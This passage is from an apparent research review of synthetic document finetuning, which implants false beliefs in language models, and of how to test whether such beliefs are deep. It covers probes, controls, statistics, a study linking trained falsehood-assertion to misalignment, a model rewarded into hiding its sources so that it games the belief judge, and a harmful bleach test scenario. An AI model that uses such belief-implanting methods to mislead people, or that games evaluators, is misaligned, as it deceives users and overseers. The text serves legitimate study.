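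Part of this contrast may arise because a prompted model is told to accept the claim and later told to doubt it, and it may follow the later instruction. After SDF, there is no earlier instruction to override. A debate is a fairer comparison because the opponent gives arguments instead of instructions. Prompted models often gave up their claims in debates too, though less decisively. In a debate about the Kansas vote, the prompted model admitted that its account didn't entirely add up but did not fully abandon it.

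### What the standard truth probe misses

The standard truth probe is much worse than a debate at distinguishing prompting from SDF. Except for the most egregious claims, a prompt alone usually made the probe label the false answer true and the true answer false. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on activations from layer 35 of Llama's 80 layers, using 200 statements built from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They checked that it also worked on other collections of simple statements.

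A model can therefore pass this probe for a claim and still abandon the claim when asked to examine it. This is probably because a model's activations depend on everything it has read in the conversation. After a prompt about professional bakers and their 450°F ovens, "450°F" is the right answer in that context, and the probe may be detecting only that. A pass is somewhat more informative for an SDF model, which has no such prompt, but it needs support from tests that the prompted model fails.

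The adversarial probe separated the methods better. It generally detected prompted claims, but it missed the most plausible claims implanted by SDF.

### The edited model

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so researchers also need a shallow case in which the parameters have changed. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method that edits single associations, for example by replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France. AlphaEdit treats one of the model's parameter matrices as a lookup table. The key is the activation at the last token of the subject ("France"), and the method changes the matrix so that this key retrieves the new object ("Rome").

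The edited models did badly on most tests. Often the edit implanted one aspect of a claim and left the rest of the story unchanged. Changing the parameters is evidently not enough to pass the generality tests. The prompted model does pass them, so the edited model is a useful complement to it.

But the comparison is unequal, because the claims in the study are whole stories. To use AlphaEdit, the experimenters had to split each universe context into single sentences and have Claude 4 Sonnet put each one into the form "subject, old object, new object". In the Kansas claim, for example, the sentence "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and topic fixes that, but the activation at the end of the subject then carries information about all the preceding words. The edit attaches the new object to that whole phrase, and may not apply when a question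 uses different words.

The amount of text also differs, but this probably matters less, since the experimenters tried many rewordings of each sentence without consistently improving the scores. A fairer comparison would test both methods on a claim that fits in one sentence, such as Rome being the capital of France. If the edited model still abandoned the claim in a debate and the SDF model did not, the weakness would be in the editing method. The present result may show only that a method for single associations is a poor way to implant a story.

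### Paraphrases and other training texts

A closer control keeps the claim the same and changes only the training texts. Slocum and colleagues tested how document variety affects implantation, using 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context as the least varied set. The model trained on these paraphrases matched the others on direct questions but scored well below them on indirect ones. Someone who asked it only direct questions, such as ones about oven temperatures, could easily conclude that the claim was deeply implanted.

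This control matches SDF more closely than the prompted or edited model does, because it uses the same training method and number of texts. The remaining difference is variety, which seems to be a cause of generality. Plain explanatory text about the claim, not written as a news article or a textbook, also did worse than full documents, even when the total number of tokens was the same.

Synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant implanted the claim as well as documents did when the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice for chat models, worked less well. The user's questions apparently help to implant the claim, perhaps because they also take it for granted.

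SDF also doesn't need a large change to the parameters. LoRA's rank sets how many parameters it adds, and the experimenters normally used rank 64. At rank 1, the smallest possible, one pass over the documents implanted the claims much less well, but ten passes restored strong belief. A low score at rank 1 may therefore mean only that training stopped too early.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues found that labeling SDF documents as false had little effect on belief outside the egregious claims. The first version put a line at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The second added a summary of the universe context that pointed out which parts were untrue. In the third, the line called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". If SDF works by persuading the model that its documents are reliable,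 these labels should have stopped it from working.

When the experimenters asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and identified the content as false. Either it does not make this judgement during training, or the judgement has little influence on what it learns. For many claims, the original Llama rated the documents as highly synthetic even without a disclaimer, and it still learned from them.

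Teaching a model about SDF did not change how strongly it believed the implanted claims either. Belief was just as strong when the model was first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post describing the method, and when the blog post was put in the system prompt of a model that had already gone through SDF.

Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. In this variant, each training conversation opened with a system prompt that gave the false universe context, called it false, and told the model that it "must pretend" it was true. The experimenters removed this prompt for the tests, and the model no longer believed the claims, including the plausible ones.

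Only the combination of the chat format and an instruction to pretend blocked implanting in every case. Conversations with a disclaimer but no instruction to pretend still implanted the plausible claims, so the chat format alone does not block implanting. An instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims and lowered scores when the model compared the two universe contexts, but it did not prevent all implanting.

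Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary, truthful behaviour unchanged. A simpler possibility is that, with the whole false story in the system prompt, the model can already predict most of the answers, so training has little error to correct and barely changes what the model says without the prompt. The documents with a summarised universe context are some evidence against this, because the summary also made the content easier to predict and implanting still worked. But a summary leaves more to learn than the full story does.

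*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers some support for the simpler explanation. In its training data, a tag in the prompt states each document's claim, with no instruction to pretend. At the lowest of three learning rates, training raised belief only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, belief also rose without the tag. So a model can learn to tie a claim to a prompt without being told to play a role. The direct test would be to repeat the conversations with the full universe context in the system prompt, but without the label "false" or the instruction to pretend.

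### Salience as a rival to belief

After training, a model may mention 450°F often because the topic is prominent in its activations. This salience can look like belief. Slocum and colleagues measured salience by counting how often a model mentioned the implanted topic in answers to other questions, whichever version of the claim it gave. A model that mentions the correct oven temperature in an answer about career choices shows salience without belief in the implanted claim.

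The experimenters also told the models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was. After SDF on the raw documents, the models could sometimes name the implanted topic. They named it about equally often when asked instead for true information they had recently learned, so the answers seem to depend on which topic is prominent and not on whether the model takes the claim to be true. Naming the topic when asked for false information is therefore not evidence that the model knows the claim is false. The answers are not evidence of belief either, since a model that firmly believed the claim should name it more often when asked for true information.

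The same control is useful for any question that seems to reveal hidden disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that asking models for their "surprising beliefs" often exposed the implanted claim. The question may work because it resembles the synthetic documents, which contain many words expressing surprise. Asking for ordinary beliefs in the same form would help show how much of the effect comes from the word "surprising".

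Salience and belief can also change separately. The masked tag and the added web pages greatly reduced the mentions without much loss of belief. Another experiment used 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 and added web text, which again lowered salience and preserved belief. Cutting the number of documents without adding web text lowered both.

For depth tests, salience matters most when the question is far from the claim. A model answering a question about cakes is likely to mention oven temperature whether or not the claim is salient. In a Fermi estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, a model with a salient claim may mention 450°F where it would never have mentioned 350°F. Because the belief rate leaves out ambiguous answers, salience may change how many answers are counted as well as how they are classified. Researchers should therefore report how often each model mentions the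 topic alongside the belief rate.

### Fine-tuning on something else

Another control is to fine-tune a model on data that contain no implanted claim, which shows what fine-tuning does by itself. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* compares training on three false claims with training on three ordinary datasets of 80,000 examples each: dialogues about booking trips, which are factually neutral; conversations with a helpful assistant, which are meant to be truthful; and mathematics problems, which are a change of subject.

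The experiment used a truth probe on 40 simple statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). The table shows the average probability of truth that the probe assigned to each group after each kind of training of Llama 3 8B. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Training data | Examples | True statements | False statements | Difference |
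|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cake claim | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics varies with location | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Trip bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The neutral and truthful conversations did not change the difference, while the false claims reduced it by 0.15 on average. The post concludes that false facts in particular make truth harder to separate from falsehood. The mathematics problems make this doubtful, because they lowered the difference by 0.13, more than the cake claim did, although they are not meant to teach anything false.

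The number of documents is another possible cause. In the 8B model, the difference fell by about 0.025 for every 10,000 synthetic documents, whichever of the three claims they described. With only three points, this pattern could be chance, and the smaller 3B model did not show it. But the two conversation datasets can't rule out an effect of document count, because they differ from the synthetic documents in style as well as in truth. The right comparison would be documents from the same pipeline about true new events, like those for a taught-true control.

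The difference between the two columns of averages shrinks in both models, but in different ways. In the 8B model, almost all the loss came from true statements, which the probe rated as less likely to be true. This looks like doubt about true statements. In the 3B model, the scores for true statements hardly moved, while those for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, which looks like credulity. Refitting the probe after training did not remove the effect.

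The same post examines whether confident beliefs resist change. For each false claim, its author used a language model to generate 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated statements, then checked them by hand. Across both models, the probability of a statement rose the most when it started low and fell the most when it started high. The rank correlation between initial probability and change averaged −0.67 for the related statements and −0.39 for their negations. The post interprets this as evidence that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

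Part of this correlation is automatic. A statement that starts at 0.02 has little room to fall, and any measurement error that makes a starting value too low also makes the later change look too large. The unrelated statements, which are the important control, showed no systematic trend. This suggests that the correlation is not purely an artefact, provided the unrelated statements' starting values were as spread out.

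This result is compatible with the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant. In the 8B model, the probe's probability rose more for the cake claim (from 0.09 to 0.47) than for the dwarf planet claim (from 0.85 to 0.94), but the cake claim still ended much lower.

### The Jacobian lens comparison

If SDF makes a model worse at separating truth from falsehood in general, an implanted claim might look true only because every claim looks a little truer. To control for this, Sutradhar and Roger test the same model on the claim it learned through SDF and on a false claim it did not learn. General damage should affect both results.

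The researchers use the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations partway through the network into words. For each layer, they fit a linear map that approximates how a change in that layer's activations would affect the final layer. They apply this map to the activations and convert the result into words with the model's own output step. As the model processes each token of an answer, they measure how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the translation. The idea is that a model repeating a claim it treats as false tends to show some sign of this before the output.

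The SDF models showed little sign of falsehood on the claims they were trained on but strong signs on other false claims. The original Qwen3-8B also showed strong signs of falsehood when the false claim was in its prompt. Prompt-conditioned SDF, with the claim in its tag, lowered the signal to about the level of an SDF model on its own claim, which was at or below the level for honest recall of true facts.

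The original model and the SDF models with unfamiliar claims would normally refuse to assert the falsehood, so Sutradhar and Roger gave them an answer written by the model trained on tagged claims. This keeps the text comparable, but it means that only some models processed their own words. The others might show more words like "wrong" simply because they would not have written the sentence. Readings taken from the prompt alone, before any answer, gave similar results, so this difference is probably not the main explanation.

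Comparing the reading with one from honest recall shows whether a low reading is still higher than for ordinary knowledge. But the lens count includes only words about falsehood. It would miss words like "fictional" or "hypothetical", which a model might produce if it treated the cake claim as a story or a "what if". The adversarial probe has a component for hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that researchers should look for such words too.

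The lens also detected a false claim that was only in the prompt, a shallow case that the standard truth probe missed. However, the two results come from different models and different prompts. The lens was tested with a bare statement in a tag, and the probe with the most convincing of 20 prompts. Running both on the same prompted model would show whether the lens is the better test.

### Real and invented things

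Nutter and colleagues' test of whether a model takes people, companies and products to be real looks for general damage in another way. It involves neither the implanted claim nor its topic. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger use, the model reads a question such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" followed by "It is". The experimenters compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word, and average over three wordings and three system prompts. Reality separation is then

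average *p*(real) for 24 real things − average *p*(real) for 24 fictional things

which is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that can't.

They tested famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, separately from names invented for the experiment, such as the Ondari River. A model can recognise Hogwarts as fictional from the many texts that call it so, but the only sign that the Ondari River is invented is that the model has no memory of it. SDF on a single claim removed much of the separation. The model trained to accept tagged claims kept most of it, even though its training covered about a thousand claims.

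Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the loss, because all the models scored within noise of the original model on tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A researcher who uses such benchmarks to show that SDF left the rest of the model intact could miss a change that matters for depth tests, since a model that accepts a claim about the Ondari River may accept other unfamiliar claims just as easily.

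The tagged model did better, but this doesn't show that teaching more falsehoods is harmless. Its training data also included true claims in the tag and ordinary questions answered by the original model, and the tag gave it a way to confine the false claims to certain prompts. Nutter and colleagues found that a masked tag reduced belief in fictional things, which is consistent with the tag having helped. To find out which of these features protects the model, researchers would have to add them to single-claim SDF one at a time.

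### Instructed and immersive falsehoods

Two models can assert the same falsehood in every answer but differ in the other effects of their training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B twelve false claims in two ways. One claim was that Remain won the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. They chose only subjects where a truth probe showed that the unmodified model clearly favoured the true version.

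For the instructed version, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit doing so. For the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. The model answered the same kinds of question under each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the questions and answers, without the prompts. Each version had a matched control that used the true claim.

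They measured what remained of the old belief with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive value means that the probe still scores the true version as more likely to be true than the false one. After immersive training, the value was negative for most models, so the false version scored higher. Instructed training preserved more of the old belief.

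The side effect was misalignment, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. The researchers measured it with two existing sets of questions. On the first set, instructed training caused more misalignment than immersive training for all twelve claims. On the second, it did so for eleven, and the two methods tied on the twelfth, a claim about mitochondria. The gap varied by claim, from almost nothing to large. Models trained on the true versions of the claims stayed at the usual rate of misalignment.

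Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that misalignment comes from a model asserting what it still represents as false. Among the instructed models, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the first set of questions (excluding a claim about Pluto that did not fit) and at 0.77 on the second. This correlation across claims could also arise because well-established facts are both harder to overwrite and more disruptive to contradict. Comparing the two versions of the same claim rules out that explanation, and the instructed version still produced more misalignment.

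The system prompts were absent from the training data, so the instruction can't have had this effect directly, and the difference must come from the answers. A simple classifier that counts words could tell the two sets of answers apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a subject it had not seen. The immersive answers may contain more of the details that make a false world coherent, as a universe context does in SDF. Surviving belief can't be the whole explanation either, because the immersive models were less misaligned at the same level of surviving belief.

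The choice of measure matters too. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on increasingly wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The truth probe became less and less able to distinguish the wrong answers from right ones, which suggested that the falsehoods were being implanted. In multiple-choice questions, however, the same models still gave the true answer a higher probability, which suggested that they had kept the original knowledge.

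Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs and did not test SDF or events after the knowledge cutoff, but their design would transfer easily. Researchers could generate two sets of documents for the cake claim, one from a coherent universe context and one from a bare instruction to be wrong about oven temperatures. They could then train a model on each set and give both models the debate and the related tasks. This would show whether the model with less surviving belief in 350°F also defends 450°F more firmly.

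## How many facts are needed, and how to test for equal depth

How precisely a study can compare SDF with pretraining depends mainly on how many claims it includes. Asking a model forty questions about oven temperatures reveals a lot about the cake claim but little about SDF in general. If the model has accepted 450°F, most of its answers will reflect that, so the forty answers are close to one observation repeated forty times.

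### Counting claims instead of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions a researcher could have asked. The standard error estimates how much the average score would vary from one such sample to the next. The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about the same claim form a cluster whose answers tend to agree, so Miller corrects the formula:

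SE(clustered) = √(SE² + *S* / *n*²)

Here SE is the usual standard error and *n* is the number of answers. Each answer differs from the overall average by some amount, positive or negative. *S* is the sum of the products of these differences for every two answers about the same claim, with each pair counted twice. When the answers about a claim fall on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the corrected standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's corrected error was about three times the usual one.

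Suppose a researcher tests 24 claims with 40 questions each. The average belief rate is 80%, and the claims' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The usual formula, which treats all 960 answers as independent, gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Correcting for the variation between claims gives 4.2 points, which is what about 90 independent answers would give. The researcher can get the same result more simply by averaging the answers for each claim and treating the 24 averages as the data.

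With the same assumptions, more questions per claim barely help, while more claims help a lot:

| Claims | Questions per claim | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 4.2 |
| 24 | 400 | 9,600 | 4.1 |
| 96 | 10 | 960 | 2.3 |

Asking the same question several times helps even less, because it only averages out the randomness in the model's answers to that question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing model tests, can treat these repeats as a cluster too.

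Some studies are smaller than they appear when measured by the number of claims tested. Slocum and colleagues used 24 claims in their main experiments, but only six in their tests of longer reasoning and of model size. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages three measures of belief over five claims, so it has only five observations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* has a bank of more than 10,000 claims, but its comparison with ordinary SDF uses only 25 of them, or about six per category if the categories are equally represented.

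### Intervals for five claims

In the adversarial probe experiment, the probe missed three of the five false claims about events before the knowledge cutoff and all five about events after it. The exact 95% interval for a proportion, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, shows how little these counts pin down:

- For 3 of 5, it runs from about 15% to 95%.
- For 5 of 5, it runs from about 48% to 100%.

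The 48% is the miss rate at which five misses in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, since 0.48⁵ is about 0.025. So the probe might miss anywhere from about half to nearly all after-cutoff claims of this kind.

The two results don't show a difference between the categories either. The probe caught two of the ten claims, both from the before-cutoff group. If it had been equally likely to catch any of the ten, this would have happened 22% of the time.

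The usual formula, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on counts this small. For 3 of 5 it gives 17% to 103%, and for 5 of 5 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that five claims leave no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Miller's clustered intervals were also unreliable on small samples.

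Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer a Bayesian interval or the approximate Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for 3 of 5 and 57% to 100% for 5 of 5, so using it doesn't change the conclusion much.

None of these intervals account for variation between training runs. Slocum and colleagues implanted the probe's claims together in one model, so any peculiarity of that run could have affected every claim at once. They would have to repeat the whole run to find out how much this matters.

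### Why "no significant difference" does not show equal depth

Suppose a researcher implants five claims and compares them with five reference facts in a debate. The claims average 80%, the facts average 95%, and each group has a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from −14 to 44 points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and the researcher might report that the implanted claims were as deep as real knowledge.

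But the interval also includes a gap of 40 points, so the study was too small to distinguish equal depth from a serious weakness. If "no significant difference" counted as success, testing fewer claims would make success more likely.

Using a sample large enough to detect a difference only partly solves the problem. Assuming the same standard deviation, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 63 claims and 63 reference facts for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. A study of that size would still miss such a gap one time in five, so failing to find one is only moderate evidence that it doesn't exist.

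### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test assumes that the two groups differ by more than some margin, whereas a standard significance test assumes no difference. Before the experiment, the researcher sets the margin at the largest gap that would still count as equal depth, such as 10 points. Afterward, they calculate a confidence interval for the gap and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

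An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The true gap can't lie beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%.

To calculate the number of claims needed, let *σ* be the standard deviation across claims, *n* the number in each group, and *Δ* the margin.

1. The standard error of the gap is *σ*√(2/*n*).
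2. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed gap.
3. If the true gap is zero, the observed gap will fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time.
4. For an 80% chance that the whole interval fits, the margin must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (2.93 × *σ* / *Δ*)²

With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1, the test needs about 69 claims and 69 reference facts. The published sets are much smaller. At the same power, 24 per group would require widening the margin to 0.17, and five per group would require at least 0.37.

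The figure of 69 per group also holds only if the true gap is exactly zero. If SDF claims are really 5 points weaker, which is still within the 10-point margin, the study needs about 198 per group, because the confidence interval then has only 5 points of room on that side instead of 10. If the true gap is zero but the margin is halved to 5 points, the study needs about 274 per group, about four times as many.

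Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who has observed a 12-point gap could choose a 20-point margin. One way to choose the margin is to compare the reference facts with a known shallow case, such as a prompted model. If that model scores 40 points below the reference facts in a debate, a 10-point margin excludes most of what we would call shallow. If it scores only 8 points below, the same margin would count a prompted belief as deep.

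Some results will remain inconclusive. If the gap is 4 points with a 90% interval from −3 to 11, the researcher has shown neither a difference nor equivalence within 10 points. A very large study might show both. If the interval ran from 1 to 5 points, for example, SDF would be slightly weaker than pretraining, but by less than the researcher cares about.

Depth could also be equivalent on average even if results are good for plausible claims and poor for egregious ones. To conclude that depth is equal within each category, a researcher needs about 69 claims per category.

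Using 69 claims is expensive but possible. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 per claim for documents, so 69 claims would cost about $5,500. They estimate that a cheaper generator, GPT-4.1 Nano, would lower the price to $16 per claim, or about $1,100 in total. The researcher would still have to train 69 copies of the model.

### Saving claims with matched pairs

Matching each implanted claim with its own reference fact can reduce the number of facts needed. The researcher then analyses the difference between the two scores in each pair. If a topic is hard to defend in a debate, both scores drop, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared difficulty.

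The saving depends on the correlation *r* between the two scores across pairs:

number of pairs = 69 × (1 − *r*)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of pairs needed to about 35, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it to about 21. Miller recommends the same technique for comparing two models on the same questions. In a worked example, he reports that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half, and the counts above follow the formula.

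Matching on topic and exposure should raise the correlation, but researchers need a pilot study to measure how much. Scores for two versions of one news event, each taught to its own copy of the model, may be closely correlated. Scores for a kitchen fact and the cake claim may hardly be correlated, especially if every kitchen fact gets a perfect score, because scores that never vary can't correlate with anything. Each pair also needs its own reference. If the yeast fact is the reference for ten baking claims, its quirks affect all ten gaps and the pairs are no longer independent.

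### Refusals and discarded answers

An equivalence test with a large enough sample can still mislead if the two scores cover different kinds of answers. For example, the belief rate excludes refusals, which make up about 50% of the unmodified model's responses to after-cutoff questions but only about 20% of the fine-tuned models'.

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about an invented event. The unmodified model answers 50 and supports the false version in 35 of those answers, a belief rate of 70%. The fine-tuned model answers those 50 questions the same way. It also answers 30 questions the unmodified model refused, and supports the false version in 29 of them. Its belief rate is therefore 64 out of 80, or 80%. The rate is 10 points higher, although nothing changed on the questions both models answered.

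Without the refused answers, we can only put limits on the change. The unmodified model's support could have been anywhere from 35%, if every refusal had been an answer against the claim, to 85%, if every refusal had been an answer for it. The same limits for the fine-tuned model are 64% and 84%, so the change could be anywhere from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 49.

Refusals can also make an implanted claim look as deeply held as a reference fact. Suppose the fine-tuned model is asked 100 questions about an implanted after-cutoff claim, refuses 20, and supports the claim in 76 of the other 80. It answers all 100 questions about a reference fact from pretraining and supports the fact in 95. Both belief rates are 95% if refusals are excluded. As shares of all questions, the rates are 76% and 95%, a 19-point gap that is nearly twice the 10-point margin.

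A model may refuse to answer only because the date is too recent, so counting refusals as disbelief is also wrong. Researchers can report separate counts of answers that support the claim, answers that support its rival, ambiguous answers and refusals. They can then check whether the conclusion holds both for all questions and for only those that both models answered. Asking only for the letter of one of two options should also reduce refusals.

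### How the judge treats silence

Answers that never mention the claim raise a similar problem, and Slocum and colleagues told the judge to handle them differently in different tests. For causal implications, the judge counts an answer as support for the truth if it fits the truth and mentions nothing specific to the false version. For Fermi estimates, the judge labels an answer that mentions neither version ambiguous, and the experimenters discard it.

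If 16 of 40 answers about running a bakery mention 450°F, 4 mention 350°F, and 20 mention no temperature, the belief rate is 80% (16 of 20) under the Fermi rule and 40% (16 of 40) under the causal rule. A researcher who saw these two scores might conclude that the claim affects rough calculations more than direct consequences, even though both scores come from the same answers.

The causal rule also treats implanted claims and true reference facts differently. Suppose 16 answers about yeast support the true account, 4 support an invented rival and 20 mention neither. The rule counts those 20 in favour of the true account, which scores 36 out of 40, or 90%. The cake claim scored 40% with the same pattern of answers. Under the Fermi rule, both score 80%. A test for equal depth therefore needs a rule that treats answers mentioning neither account the same way for both groups, and a judge who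 doesn't know which account is true.

### An attempt to replicate and improve the metrics

The Alignment Forum post that describes models as having belief-like tendencies also reports a small replication of Wang and colleagues' SDF tests. Its author implanted the claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 10,000 documents and 50 questions for each of four tests, and Llama 3.3 70B trained on the documents three times. The scores ranged from 48% to 78%, roughly matching the original results for egregious claims.

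The author then tried to reach high scores without any training. Stating the honey claim in the system prompt produced low scores on most of the four tests. Adding ten examples of a model going along with obvious falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, raised the scores above the fine-tuned model's on all four. The model scored 100% on every test when it was simply told to pretend that the claim was true. It still scored close to 100% when the prompt also included a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.

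The tests could not distinguish belief from role-play. The pretending model in Slocum and colleagues' later study did much worse when challenged, perhaps because the warning also told it to reason from first principles. So the wording of a challenge may determine whether it exposes pretence.

For a better test, the author looked for a claim that a model would refuse to play along with because doing so could hurt someone, and chose the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink. In the test questions, users made clear that they planned to drink it undiluted. A model that really held the claim should encourage them, while one that was pretending should warn them.

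No method scored well, including SDF. The author's main guess was too little training. A commenter who had worked on SDF suggested that the documents might be at fault, because another model, Qwen, had written them and may have contradicted the claim in places. The low scores therefore don't show whether the test works. The author later found that the test's logic was also flawed, because a harmful answer doesn't prove belief. The model R1 gave harmful answers while writing in its reasoning that the scenario was fictional.

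The replication used one claim for each experiment, so its 50 questions per test provide little evidence about how well SDF works in general. The result for the pretend instruction is more useful, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can get a perfect score on a test without holding the claim.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test that is too easy can make any two groups look equivalent. If implanted claims and reference facts all score about 98%, the gap between the groups is close to zero and the scores hardly vary, so even a small study will show equivalence within a 10-point margin. The two groups might still score differently on a harder test.

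When Slocum and colleagues compared models of different sizes, scores on open-ended questions were already near the maximum and changed little with size. But larger models scored higher for belief in the implanted claims on two-option questions and the comparison of universe contexts. The open-ended scores alone would have suggested that size made little difference.

Every equivalence test should include a known shallow case, such as a model that is only prompted to assert the claim or is pretending to believe it. If that model also scores within the margin, the test can't show equal depth, however many claims it covers. The researcher can then make the test harder, for instance by lengthening the debate until scores on the reference facts start to fall, and compare the groups again.

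### Tuning a method on the claims used to judge it

Researchers usually improve a method by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best scores. Some of that version's advantage is luck, which won't carry over to new claims. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the best-scoring prompt will appear about 9 points better than it is.

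Slocum and colleagues chose the best of 20 prompts. That selection favours prompting on the test they used to make it, so it can't explain why SDF did better. But they also refined SDF, and reference facts don't go through any such refinement. Any luck in refining SDF makes implanted claims look closer to ordinary knowledge than they are.

They developed SDF on Llama 3 70B, which also had the highest belief scores, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether Llama is easier to change or whether they had adapted the method to it. Gemma and Qwen 3 (without written reasoning) sometimes scored about 20 points lower on two-option questions and the comparison of contexts, though differences between model families were usually small. A 20-point drop is twice the margin in the worked example, so equivalence on Llama would not guarantee equivalence on other models.

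The usual remedy is to divide the claims before starting, develop the method on one set, and use the other only for the final test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports results on claims left out of training, but those claims came from the same generator as the training claims. Belief rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets, which suggests that claims from an outside source make a stricter test.

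Training can also target the score directly. In one stage of the same study, a model received a reward whenever it acted on the claim in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source, which is almost exactly how the researchers define belief. The model then named its source less often and held on to the claim more often when users challenged its answers. On questions that took the truth for granted, its belief rate fell slightly. The researchers warn that this training makes the study's belief scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned what the judge rewards without holding the claims any more deeply.
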